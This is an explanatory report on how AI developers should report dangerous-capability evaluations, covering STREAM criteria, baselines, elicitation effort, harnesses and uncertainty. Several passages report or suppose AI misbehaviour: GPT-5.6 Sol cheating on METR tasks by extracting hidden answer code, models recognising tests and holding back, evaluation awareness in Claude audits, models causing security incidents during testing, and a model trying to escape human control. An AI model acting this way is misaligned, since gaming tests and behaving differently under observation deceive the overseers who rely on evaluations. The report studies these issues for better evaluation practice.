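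Legal liability could also make a stated conclusion informative. SB 53's ban on materially false statements should deter a company from publishing "threshold not reached" when its own committee decided the opposite. It would do much less about weak elicitation or a generous reading of the threshold, because the Act has a good-faith exception. Grossman describes a warranty as a stronger device for sellers who can't explain their quality. A lawyer who charges $10,000 if she wins and $1,000 if she loses doesn't need to describe her past cases. Similarly, a developer's conclusion would tell readers more if the developer promised to pay for any catastrophe its model contributed to. The Act's penalty of at most $1 million is much weaker than such a promise, and no company could pay in full for the worst outcomes.

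The remaining argument is that most readers can't use raw scores. Grossman points out that a doctor might need to give a patient four years of medical training to explain his work on ulcers. He also warns that sellers who fear lawsuits may disclose so much that buyers can't find what matters. That is a fair worry about a system card of more than 200 pages. But a developer can publish its scores beneath a plain conclusion, and readers who can't interpret the scores can still benefit if someone else does. Stein-Perlman needed the four biology results to dispute OpenAI's view of o3, and people who don't read system cards could then read his objection.

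## What makes a test result interpretable?

A reader can learn very little from a score of 46% on a virology test without knowing what the questions were like, how well people do on them and what score would have worried the developer. In August 2025, McCaslin and colleagues published a checklist of such details called STREAM (A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports). They based their draft on shortcomings they had seen in developers' reports and revised it after consulting 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies. Two months later, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti used STREAM to grade reports by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025).

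The first version of STREAM covers only benchmarks (fixed sets of scored questions or tasks) about chemical and biological weapons.

### The six groups of criteria

STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups:

| Group | Criteria | What the developer reports | What a reader can't tell without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The ability and the kind of attacker the test is about, the scores that would count as evidence, and a sample question | Whether the test has much to do with making a weapon |
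| Test construction and grading | 9 | The number of questions, the answer format, the source of the answer key, and who or what did the grading | How hard the test was, and whether the marks are reliable |
| Elicitation | 3 | The version of the model, the safeguards that were switched on, and the prompting and tools | Whether the model could have done better |
| Model performance | 3 | Average or best scores, their uncertainty, and results under other test conditions | Whether the model sometimes does much better than its average |
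| Baseline | 5 | Human scores and how people took the test, or a reason for having none and another comparison | Whether the score is high or low |
| Interpretation | 5 | How the results led to the conclusion, what would have changed it, what the developer expects soon, how long its staff had to consider the results, and any disagreements | Whether different results would have led to a different conclusion |

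Some of the criteria are alternatives, so at most 23 normally apply to one test. For example, a developer either reports a human baseline or explains why it has none.

Each criterion has a minimum and, usually, some further requirements for full credit. For test size, the minimum is the number of questions the model answered. If these came from a longer test, full credit also requires the length of the original and an explanation of how the developer chose the subset. A report earns half a point for meeting the minimum and a whole point if it also includes all or most of the rest. It earns nothing if any part of the minimum is missing. Only information in the report counts, so a developer gets no credit for expert scores that appear in the benchmark's original paper unless the report repeats them.

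A reader needs the human experts' scores to make much use of a test result, but she can probably manage without knowing how the developer recruited those experts. McCaslin and colleagues therefore seem too strict in thinking that a report must get full marks on every criterion to give outsiders enough for independent scrutiny.

The points measure reporting rather than test quality, so McCaslin and colleagues warn against using the grades to judge whether a model is safe.

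### Scores that rule an ability in or out

STREAM asks developers to state whether a test could give strong evidence that the model has a dangerous ability, or that it lacks one. For full credit, they must also name the scores that would count as such evidence, justify them and state whether they chose them before or after running the test.

The standard includes a sample answer about an invented multiple-choice test on which science undergraduates average 60%. In it, an imaginary developer treats a score below 60% as strong evidence that the model can't troubleshoot laboratory work at an expert's level, because picking the right answer from a list is probably much easier than helping with real experiments. But the developer treats a score above 60% as only minor evidence that the model can.

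The same test can be informative in one direction and not in the other. The reader from the previous section thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous ability. Suppose that 95% of dangerous models and 60% of harmless ones pass an easy test. Out of 1,000 models, 10 of the 200 dangerous ones and 320 of the 800 harmless ones would fail. A failure should therefore lower her estimate to 10/330, or about 3%, while a pass should raise it only to 190/670, or about 28%.

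Now suppose the test is hard, and only 50% of dangerous models and 5% of harmless ones pass. A pass should raise her estimate to about 71%, but a failure should lower it only to about 12%. "The model did badly on our test" could therefore mean a 3% risk or a 12% risk, and she can't tell which unless the developer explains what kind of test it was.

A developer that picks its cut-off after seeing the score can always set it slightly above that score. The 50% cut-off in the invented virology test would therefore be much less credible if the developer chose it the day after the results came in.

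### A sample question

Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 included results from a private test of 33 "bioweapons knowledge questions". The report said the test covered specific steps in making a weapon, but Reed and colleagues point out that readers couldn't tell what the model had to do. The questions might have asked for facts or for plans, and a short summary might have been enough for full marks. A high score would be much more worrying on a test of planning than on a test of textbook facts.

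One sample question and answer would have settled much of this, so STREAM asks for one. To get full credit, the developer must also say whether the example is typical of the test. Otherwise, a developer whose model had done alarmingly well could publish the easiest question and lead readers to think the rest were just as easy.

Developers have two plausible reasons to refuse to publish a sample question. It might help an attacker, or it might end up in the training data of future models, which could then score well without having the skill. For hazardous questions, STREAM allows heavy redaction. In its example, McCaslin and colleagues black out the pathogen and roughly 1,000 words of procedure, but a reader can still see that the question asks for a complete laboratory protocol and is of about average difficulty for the test. OpenAI published a redacted example in 2024, so this is feasible.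 The worry about training data is a good reason to keep most of a test private, but a developer loses little by publishing one question out of 33.

### Answer formats and graders

The same questions can be easy or hard depending on how the model has to answer. If each question has five options and only one is correct, a model that guesses will be right 20% of the time. If one or more options could be correct, there are 31 possible answers, and a guess will be right only about 3% of the time.

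The test format affected what readers could learn from OpenAI's report on o3. The report included the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks models to troubleshoot laboratory procedures. OpenAI used a form with one right answer per question, and o3 and an earlier model, o1, both scored 59%. A reader would have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at this. SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation that created the test, recommends a harder form in which the model must identify every correct option. When SecureBio gave both models that form, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier form may no longer have been able to distinguish between the two models.

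The format may not explain the whole difference, because OpenAI used an early version of the test with slightly different questions. OpenAI also couldn't have known that it was departing from the recommended method, since SecureBio published its recommendation after o3's report came out. OpenAI named the format it used but didn't explain how it might affect the scores. It did explain this clearly for another test, ProtocolQA, which it had changed from multiple choice to open-ended answers.

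Open-ended answers avoid some problems with guessing, but someone has to grade them. STREAM asks who the graders were, how they worked and how much they agreed. An average can hide important disagreements, such as the one among chemistry experts who rated the help they got from Mythos 5.1. If another AI model does the grading, the developer should name it and report whether anyone compared its marks with those of human experts. Researchers have found that automated graders can recognise answers from models in their own family and mark them more generously.

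### Baselines

Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro included no human scores and compared the model only with earlier Gemini models. Readers could see that it was somewhat better than the earlier ones, but not whether any of the models was good enough to worry about.

Reed and colleagues redrew the company's chart to include human experts' scores from published papers. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of the six tests, and on the other three the difference was plausibly within the margin of error. This does not prove that the model could help someone make a weapon, but the scores alone couldn't rule out expert-level knowledge. That is hard to tell from a chart that only compares Gemini models with each other.

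One of the six comparisons is unfair to the experts, who took the harder form of the virology test while Gemini took the easier one. Reed and colleagues disclose this beneath their chart, but readers still can't tell from the virology scores whether Gemini was better than the experts.

McCaslin and colleagues warn that comparisons with other models can have a "ratcheting" effect. If five successive models each score six points more than the one before, every report can truthfully describe a small improvement, although scores have risen by 30 points in total. Human scores provide a more stable comparison. STREAM doesn't require them, because some tests would be illegal or too expensive to give to people, and models already far outperform people on others. In such cases, the developer should explain why it has no human scores and offer an alternative, such as a panel's judgement of which scores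 would be concerning.

Human scores can mislead too. STREAM asks developers to report the experts' qualifications, the time and tools they had, and what motivated them to do well. "Expert" could mean a professor of virology or someone with a doctorate in another branch of biology. If the experts were badly paid and rushed, their scores will be low and the model will look more dangerous than it is.

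Much of this fits into a few lines. SecureBio reported that a pre-release OpenAI model scored 52.0% on the virology test, based on at least ten runs with no refusals. It added that the model had outperformed every expert who had taken the test. Readers can tell that refusals did not lower this score, unlike in the invented test.

### What would have changed the conclusion

A developer usually bases its conclusion on several tests, so readers need to know more than the cut-off for each one. If a model exceeds the cut-off on two tests out of five, for example, readers need to know whether the developer would have called the model dangerous if the model had exceeded three, or would have released it with ordinary safeguards regardless.

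STREAM therefore asks developers to state what evidence would have "falsified" their conclusion, meaning led them to a different one. For full credit, a developer must also state whether it registered these criteria in advance, publicly or with a credible third party. In the standard's model answer, an imaginary developer would have raised the risk level if at least three of five conditions had held. Two of the conditions were that the AI model scored above the experts' average on at least two benchmarks and that it improved novices' performance by at least 30 percentage points. The developer had sent the list to the British and American governments' AI testing institutes before running the tests.

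None of the three reports that Reed and colleagues examined contained a concrete statement of this kind. Anthropic published thresholds for individual tests but did not explain how it would combine the results. OpenAI's framework describes "indicative thresholds" that the company sets in advance, and Reed and colleagues would like more of these to be made public.

Reed and colleagues ask only for an indicative list of conditions, which the developer can revise as it learns more. They accept much of the objection that the science is too young for fixed rules and that a developer's experts need to weigh all the evidence together. If OpenAI had published such a list before testing o3, readers could have seen whether the model's strong biology scores met the conditions. If the scores did, OpenAI would have had to explain why it had set its own list aside.

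STREAM's other criteria in this group include how long the people who made the judgement had to consider the results, because some developers have allowed only hours or days before a release. STREAM also asks whether anyone disagreed and what happened next. In the model answer, three of the eight core members of a safety team object to the risk rating, and the company keeps the rating but agrees to test the model again sooner. Finally, the developer should predict how much the model might improve over the next three to six months as people find better ways to use it, because a model just below a threshold may soon cross it.

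### How three reports scored

The three reports came out between April and June 2025, before STREAM existed. For most of the tests, two of the study's three authors graded the report independently. All three then met to discuss each grade and settled a few persistent disagreements by majority vote. They sent the results to the companies' safety teams and considered any objections before finalising the grades. Only one analyst made the initial assessment of the Gemini report, for lack of time.

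OpenAI's reporting was best for ProtocolQA, where it at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23, for a set of tests from the biology benchmark LAB-Bench. Google DeepMind scored no more than 5 of 19 for any test.

The developers could have made their reports much better by copying each other. Across all the tests in the three reports, 8 of the 23 criteria were fully met by at least one developer, and 16 were fully or partly met by at least one. On the virology test, for example, the Gemini report gave labelled confidence intervals (ranges that show how precise a score is) but no human scores, while the other two gave human scores but no confidence intervals. Some gaps would have taken only minutes to fill, because the number of questions or the experts' results were already in the benchmark's original paper.

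No report met the remaining seven criteria for any test. Reed and colleagues single out sample questions, full details of elicitation and the conditions that would have changed the conclusion. They suggest that developers may not have thought of these or may have had practical reasons to omit them. Concerns about security or trade secrets could explain the missing details of elicitation, but they are a weaker excuse for not stating what would have changed the conclusion, since a developer can usually do that without revealing anything dangerous. A more likely reason, though this is speculation, is that such a statement could embarrass the developer later.

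These grades cover a few unusually detailed reports at one point in time. Reed and colleagues could not usefully compare some other companies, which had published too little or nothing, so the industry as a whole was probably worse. They also had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed.

All three authors had helped to write STREAM, so they presumably understood the criteria better than anyone else but were unlikely to conclude that the criteria were the wrong ones. They acknowledge that reasonable people could disagree with some of their grades, and they published their reasons for each grade so that others can check them.

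The totals are a crude measure because every criterion counts equally. A report could lose one point for omitting every human score or for not predicting the model's future performance, even though the human scores would be much more useful to a reader.

### Beyond benchmarks

The most important evidence may come from tests that STREAM doesn't grade. In STREAM's model answer about risk, the developer relies mainly on an uplift study and treats a multiple-choice benchmark as supporting evidence. An uplift study measures how much an AI model improves people's performance on a task. STREAM gives only provisional advice on reporting such studies. For example, it recommends that developers explain whom they counted as a novice and how they stopped participants who weren't given the model from using other AI tools after hours. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*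 (2026), which cites STREAM, covers studies that assign participants to groups at random, as many uplift studies do.

STREAM also grades only the tests that a report includes. A developer that ran six tests and left out the two most alarming would lose no points for the omission, unless it had to mention them as evidence for its overall conclusion. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for reporting AI tests in general, includes questions about whether the evaluators tested earlier versions of the model without reporting the results, and how they deal with the risk of selective reporting.

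McCaslin and colleagues expected to update STREAM, but as of October 2026 no second version seems to have appeared, and no developer seems to have publicly committed to following the first. Governments have been working on related guidance. NIST, the US standards agency, invited comments until 31 March 2026 on *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft of voluntary practices for testing language models. In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document*, which gives advice on automated tests, including how to design them and find errors in them.

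*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department (ISED), advises evaluators to state clearly what a test is for and to document their methods, including metrics and datasets. The advice is sensible, but a developer could claim to have followed it after writing very little. McCaslin and colleagues tried to prevent this by replacing broad questions with narrow ones. They rejected "Does it describe how the test was developed?" and asked instead whether the report describes the question-writers' experience in the field and states whether anyone independently reviewed the answer key.

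## How can a reader tell how hard the developer tried?

A low score on a dangerous-capability evaluation is reassuring only if the testers made a serious effort to get a high one. STREAM asks developers to report that effort, and none of the three reports Reed and colleagues graded did so fully. The omission matters because testers may give a model less computing power, fewer attempts or weaker tools than its later users will have, as *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out.

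### Low scores and small budgets

Testers can measure part of their effort in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. With a bigger token budget, a model can reason for longer, try more ideas and correct more of its mistakes. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models budgets of 5 million to 100 million tokens per attempt on seven benchmarks (*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, 2026). On several, including tests of cybersecurity and advanced mathematics, scores kept improving as budgets rose well beyond the usual size.

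Some abilities don't show up at all when the token budget is small. AISI's *More compute, more capability* describes a simulated cyberattack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. Testers who stopped at 10 million could have wrongly concluded that no model was capable of the attack.

AISI also estimates how long a cyber task can be, in human working time, before a model's success rate drops below 80%. For the newest models, raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million increased this estimate from about 2 hours to about 14. AISI says the longest task in the set takes 12 hours, so the higher figure is partly extrapolation. Older models gained less from extra tokens, so a developer that gives every model the same small budget for consistency will tend to underestimate its newest model the most.

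More effort doesn't always raise a model's score. On a benchmark of medical conversations, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI finds that extra tokens help most where a model can check its own work, for instance by running code. Some low scores therefore reflect the model's limits, and testers can get some idea of which ones by continuing until the score stops rising. But McFadyen and colleagues warn that a plateau may instead come from a time limit or some other restriction in the test.

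How much effort is enough depends on who might misuse the model. In guidelines for testers, METR (2024) recommended measuring what a model could do after plausible further training and other improvements, because an attacker might make them. In its framework, one developer promises to match the resources of the attackers it is concerned about. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scores the framework 75% on this commitment and recommends more detail about those resources.

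A developer can also test its own method. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) recommends a "positive control", which means trying the same procedure on a model known to have the ability. If the procedure finds the ability there nine times out of ten, and rarely raises a false alarm on harmless models, finding nothing in the new model is good evidence that the ability is absent. Finding nothing is weak evidence if the procedure succeeds on the control only three times out of ten. A positive control isn't possible for an ability that no model has yet shown.

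### What the summary should state

A reader needs seven facts to judge the effort behind a score:

- the exact version of the model, and when the developer tested it;
- which safeguards were on, and how the testers scored refusals;
- the tools and the harness (the software that presents the test to the model and manages its memory), including any reasoning setting;
- the number of attempts, and whether the model found out if an answer was right;
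- the limit on tokens, time or money for each attempt;
- any training the model received for the task;
- whether scores were still rising when testing stopped.

Some of these details, such as the number of attempts, need careful wording. McFadyen and colleagues ran each model five times per task under each set of conditions, but allowed it up to 999 submissions in each run. In one condition, they also told the model whether each submission was correct. Describing this as "five attempts" would be very misleading. Feedback can even make a test meaningless, since a model that can keep guessing on a five-option multiple-choice question will get it right by the fifth guess.

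Academic researchers often leave out details of how they elicited a model's abilities. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited papers that test language models in fields such as medicine and law. Only 21.2% of the full-text articles on reasoning models disclosed whether reasoning was on or off. Gringras and Salahshoor argue that if a paper doesn't describe the elicitation, its claims about a model's abilities are really about one test configuration. Developers know their own models' settings and may report them better, but the same argument applies to system cards.

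### Repeated attempts

The number of attempts can greatly change a result. If a model has probability p of succeeding at each independent try, its chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k. At p = 5%, this is 5% for one try, 40% for ten and 92% for fifty. Testers who allow ten tries therefore have a 60% chance of seeing no success, even though an attacker with fifty tries would probably succeed.

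The formula works for a single task but not for an average over many tasks. In the invented virology test, the model was right in 46% of its attempts. With ten attempts per question, the formula would predict at least one correct answer on 99.8% of the questions. The actual figure was 71%, because the model got some questions wrong every time. Developers should therefore count the questions the model answered correctly at least once, rather than calculate the number from the average.

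The best result from many attempts is the relevant figure if an attacker can easily recognise a success and loses little by failing. For example, someone who asks a model for code to break into a computer can often run each version to see whether it works. Someone trying to get past a model's refusal can rephrase the request until it answers.

Whether a model succeeds at least once in many attempts is much less relevant if the user can't tell which answer is right. A novice with fifty laboratory protocols, one of which works, may have to try them one by one, which takes materials and weeks of work and increases the risk of discovery. The model's average success rate is a better guide to how much it would help the novice. The average is also a better guide when one failure would end the attempt, for example if a model trying to escape human control would be shut down the first time anyone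 noticed. But if thousands of copies of the model were running, even a small chance of success per copy would matter.

### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

The harness can matter more than anything else on the list. For example, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026 by ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind the benchmark, reports results from two harnesses. ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. It doesn't test dangerous abilities, but the harness could matter as much on a test that does.

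In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The Provider Adapter harness used OpenAI's own features for managing memory, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations. ARC Prize ran both at six levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
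|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,166) | 98.0% ($21,298) |
| Medium | 38.6% ($48,090) | 98.4% ($19,285) |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) |
| Extra high | 59.3% ($37,317) | 98.4% ($18,147) |
| Max | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 34 points higher in the adapter with no reasoning effort than in the Standard harness with maximum effort. The adapter also cost less at every effort level, so spending on a test is a poor measure of how hard the testers tried.

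A summary would have to give both the 62.7% and the 99.9% to show that Astra could solve nearly everything with its maker's own memory features, and how much its score depended on them. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, announces the 99.9% in a sentence that doesn't mention the harness. Many people, including TNW by its own admission, then compared it with the 7.8% that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored with the Standard harness. The like-for-like comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

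ARC Prize considers the Standard harness the fair way to compare companies. For catastrophic risk, the higher score is usually more relevant, because an attacker will use whatever works best. That score can be more relevant even if it comes from a harness built for one task. The Decoder reports that, with a hand-crafted harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a known game but 0% on an unfamiliar one. The 97.1% is poor evidence of general intelligence, but an attacker could also build a harness for one particular attack.

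OpenAI had already investigated Sol's low score. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages when the record grew too long. Changing these two settings raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI had good reason to look for the problem because the low score made its model look bad. A developer has much less incentive to ask whether the harness caused a low score on a weapons test, because that score makes the model look safe.

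### METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

Scoring rules can have an even larger effect. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to estimate Sol's time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model can complete half the time. But Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

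METR normally counts attempts that involved cheating as failures, which gave an estimate of about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). Discarding those attempts raised the estimate to 71 hours (13 to 11,400), and counting them as successes raised it to over 270 hours. METR does not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement.

Counting cheating as failure credits the model only for work it did, but a model that cheated might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with skills it never showed, although finding a flaw in a test is also a skill, and a worrying one in a cyberattack. Discarding attempts that involved cheating avoids both problems, but it left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

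A summary that gave only one of the two estimates would not have shown that the choice of scoring rule could change the result more than twentyfold. The 11.3 hours alone would have made Sol look fairly ordinary, about level with Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. Readers who saw only the 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, would have inferred an enormous leap.

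A single number would also have obscured the reasons for METR's conclusion. METR used other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, and the long-term trend in AI abilities, to conclude that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. Readers who want to dispute that conclusion should therefore examine this evidence first.

METR believes prompts and the wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats. When cheating is common, a summary should report how often it happened, how the testers scored it and whether the instructions forbade it.

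### Models that recognise tests

METR also saw Sol reasoning about the evaluation environment. A model that recognises a test may behave differently in real use, and more attempts may not fix this. The formula for repeated attempts assumes they are independent, but a model that held back whenever it recognised a test could fail all fifty. A positive control may not help either. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* notes that the procedure will look more reliable than it is if the new model behaves differently under test and the reference model doesn't.

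A summary should state whether the testers looked for signs that the model recognised it was being tested, how they looked, how often they found any, and whether results changed when they made the test look more like ordinary use. Finding no signs is weak evidence that the model didn't recognise the test, since it might do so without mentioning it. A statement that the testers did not check would still be worth publishing, because readers could then treat a low score with more caution.

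### The shortest useful statement

Developers can reasonably object that full details of elicitation take a lot of work to write up, might help competitors and soon go out of date. A harness can include a lot of code and many carefully written prompts, which a rival could copy. METR itself thinks it is very reasonable for developers to check outside evaluators' reports for accidentally disclosed trade secrets. The Astra results show that a better harness can make a score obsolete even if the model stays the same.

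Most of the seven facts are settings that the testers had to choose anyway, and developers can report them without publishing any code or prompts. ARC Prize, which calls itself a small nonprofit, specifies each model's name, reasoning levels and token limits. It also labels the harness, declares any tools, and explains why it has left out a reasoning level. If the testers kept logs of a run of 10 million tokens, they don't need a second experiment to check whether scores were still rising. They can count how many tasks the model had solved by 1 million and by 5 million tokens. Results go out of date, which is a good reason to include the date and the budget, so that later readers can see what nobody had yet tried.

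For the invented virology test, with a few more invented details, this would be enough:

> In March 2026, we tested the released version with its safeguards on, at the highest reasoning setting, in a plain chat harness without tools. We did not train it for the task. It made ten separate attempts at each question, using up to 50,000 tokens per attempt, without feedback. It refused to answer in 80 of the 1,000 attempts, which we counted as wrong. It averaged 46% and answered 71 of the 100 questions correctly at least once. Scores were still rising at the token limit. We did not check whether it recognised the test.

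A developer that claims to have ruled out an ability should add a sentence on how the same procedure performed on a model known to have it.

Nothing in this statement would help an attacker or a competitor much. Readers can tell from it that the refusals and the token limit probably lowered the score, so they would know not to treat 46% as the most the model can do. If the developer dislikes how that looks, it could test a helpful-only version with a higher token limit before publishing.

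## How should uncertainty be reported?

Even if a developer describes every setting of a test, readers may not know how far to trust the result. Chance affects every score, so a model that gets 46% on one set of questions would get a slightly different score on another similar set. The test may also be a poor measure of the real danger, and the people who use the results to make a decision may misjudge them. Asking more questions reduces only the effect of chance, so a summary with very precise scores can still be badly wrong.

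### Chance and the size of the test

The standard error measures how far chance typically moves a score. For a success rate p on n independent questions, it is √(p(1 − p)/n). Anthropic's private test of bioweapons knowledge for Claude Opus 4 had 33 questions. On a test of that size, a score of 60% has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4/33), or about 8.5 percentage points. The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the score, so it runs from roughly 43% to 77%. If testers repeatedly drew new sets of 33 similar questions and calculated an interval for each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the model's true success rate.

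If the developer's cut-off was 80%, the whole interval lies below it, and the developer can reasonably claim that the model's true rate does too. But if the cut-off was 70%, a model with a true rate of 70% would still score 60% or less about one time in ten, so "below the cut-off" would describe the score accurately without ruling out the ability. The developer would need about 370 questions to narrow the interval to five points in each direction.

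Repeated attempts at the same questions reduce uncertainty much less than new questions do. In the invented virology test, the model made 1,000 attempts at 100 questions and scored 46%. It did consistently well on some questions and badly on others, so the attempts were not independent. An interval that allows for this runs from about 39% to 53%, which includes the 50% cut-off. A developer that treated the attempts as independent would report 43% to 49%, which excludes it. A summary should therefore state how the developer calculated its interval.

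The cut-off in that example was itself an estimate, since it came from the average score of twelve virologists. If their individual scores typically differed from the average by 15 points, the average would be uncertain by nearly ten points in each direction.

### No successes in 30 attempts

When a model fails every attempt, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the result were certain. It is better to calculate the highest true success rate at which that many failures would not be surprising. A model that succeeds with probability p at each independent attempt has a (1 − p)^n chance of failing all n. Setting this chance to 5% gives an upper limit of 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is 9.5% for 30 attempts. Dividing three by the number of attempts gives nearly the same answer.

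| Attempts, all failed | Highest plausible success rate (95% limit) | Chance of at least one success in 50 tries at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | over 99.9% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 99% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 78% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 39% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% |

Thirty failures are good evidence that the model can't do the task reliably, but poor evidence that it would keep failing if an attacker tried 50 times. The true success rate may well be zero, since 9.5% is an upper limit, not a best guess. But a developer that wants to rule out even occasional success needs hundreds of attempts or some other argument, such as the model failing at a much easier version of the task.

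The limit also assumes that the attempts are independent. If a broken tool caused the first failure, it probably caused the other 29 as well.

### Errors that the interval leaves out

A confidence interval describes what would happen if testers repeated the test with the same equipment and marking. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that the computing set-up alone can change coding scores by more than the few percentage points that often separate the leading models. The harness and the token budget can have much larger effects, so two laboratories could publish narrow, non-overlapping intervals for the same model.

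In November 2026, Anthropic published wider advice in *Building strong safety evaluations*, which states that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it". The post is mainly about whether a model responds appropriately to requests, rather than what it can do, but much of the advice applies to both. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* lists three priorities from the post: deciding what to measure before testing, checking AI graders against human judgement, and reporting uncertainty so that readers can tell real improvements from noise. Anthropic also wants developers to document their test configurations so that others can reproduce the results.

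Checking the graders matters because their mistakes don't average out. According to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, Anthropic warns that AI graders may miss harmful information or prefer longer answers. In the invented virology test, the model gave 460 wrong answers, not counting refusals. If an AI grader had accepted one in ten of them, the score would have been 50.6%, above the cut-off. Asking ten times as many questions would narrow the interval but leave the error just as large.

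Outsiders can rarely reproduce a dangerous-capability evaluation, but the developer can repeat it, or let an outside evaluator do so, and report both scores. Repeating it may become difficult if the test environment changes. Ryan reports that Anthropic temporarily stopped running many evaluations with internet access after some of its models caused security incidents during testing. Scores from before and after that change may not be comparable, so a summary that compares two models should mention any such change.

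### Whether the test measures the danger

Steph Batalis, a biochemist at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, suggests reading safety evaluations as a scientist would read an experiment. In *What Did We Actually Measure?* (2026), she asks what a test measured and which claims that measurement supports. One of her examples tests whether a model can find errors added to published laboratory protocols. A good score is not direct evidence that the model could help a user whose own experiment has failed, although the two skills may overlap.

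Construct validity is how well a test measures what it is supposed to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language-model benchmarks, recommends that designers explicitly justify the construct validity of their benchmarks. No formula gives a margin of error for it, but a developer can at least state which way a test is likely to mislead. Anthropic's post gives the example of a model that refuses every question about suicide, which will do well on a test that counts refusals but will fail people in a crisis.

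Sometimes even the direction of a test's error is unclear. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study in which models that often reasoned about the test respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases, although many people would expect a model to behave better when it knows it is being tested. The models that did better on the test also tended to do better in real use, so the test was still useful for ranking them, but it was less reliable for estimating how often any of them would misbehave.

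Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 reports that awareness of being tested appeared to influence a choice the model made in 43% of its automated behaviour audits, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. In a post on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the card offers little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. Readers therefore know that the results may be biased, but not whether the model is safer or more dangerous than it looked. Anthropic could reduce this uncertainty by repeating some audits with the awareness suppressed, if its tools allow that, and publishing the difference in behaviour.

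### A trial with laboratory novices

For biological weapons, the main doubt about validity is whether a model that answers written questions well can help an amateur do laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the companies' safety classifiers, and 76 to use only the internet.

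The participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure, which the researchers had registered in advance, was whether a participant completed the three core tasks of growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

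These numbers are too small to show whether AI helped or hurt. The completion rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it. Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. They calculate that, with so few people finishing, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

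The researchers then combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. If the model's assumptions are right, there is a 95% probability that the true value lies in that interval. The estimated probability that AI helps at all is about 86%. The researchers turned to this analysis because few people had completed the tasks, so it deserves less weight than a planned one.

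A developer could honestly summarise the trial in one line:

> AI models did not significantly increase the share of novices who completed the core steps of building a virus (5.2% with AI, 6.6% without).

It could also honestly write this:

> Novices with AI did better at 21 of 22 laboratory steps, and the researchers estimate that AI makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely.

Most readers would take the first summary as an all-clear and the second as a warning. Both leave out the width of the intervals, the main reason the trial can't settle the question. A fairer summary would give both counts, 4 of 77 and 5 of 76, state that the trial could easily have missed a large effect, and add the later estimate with its interval.

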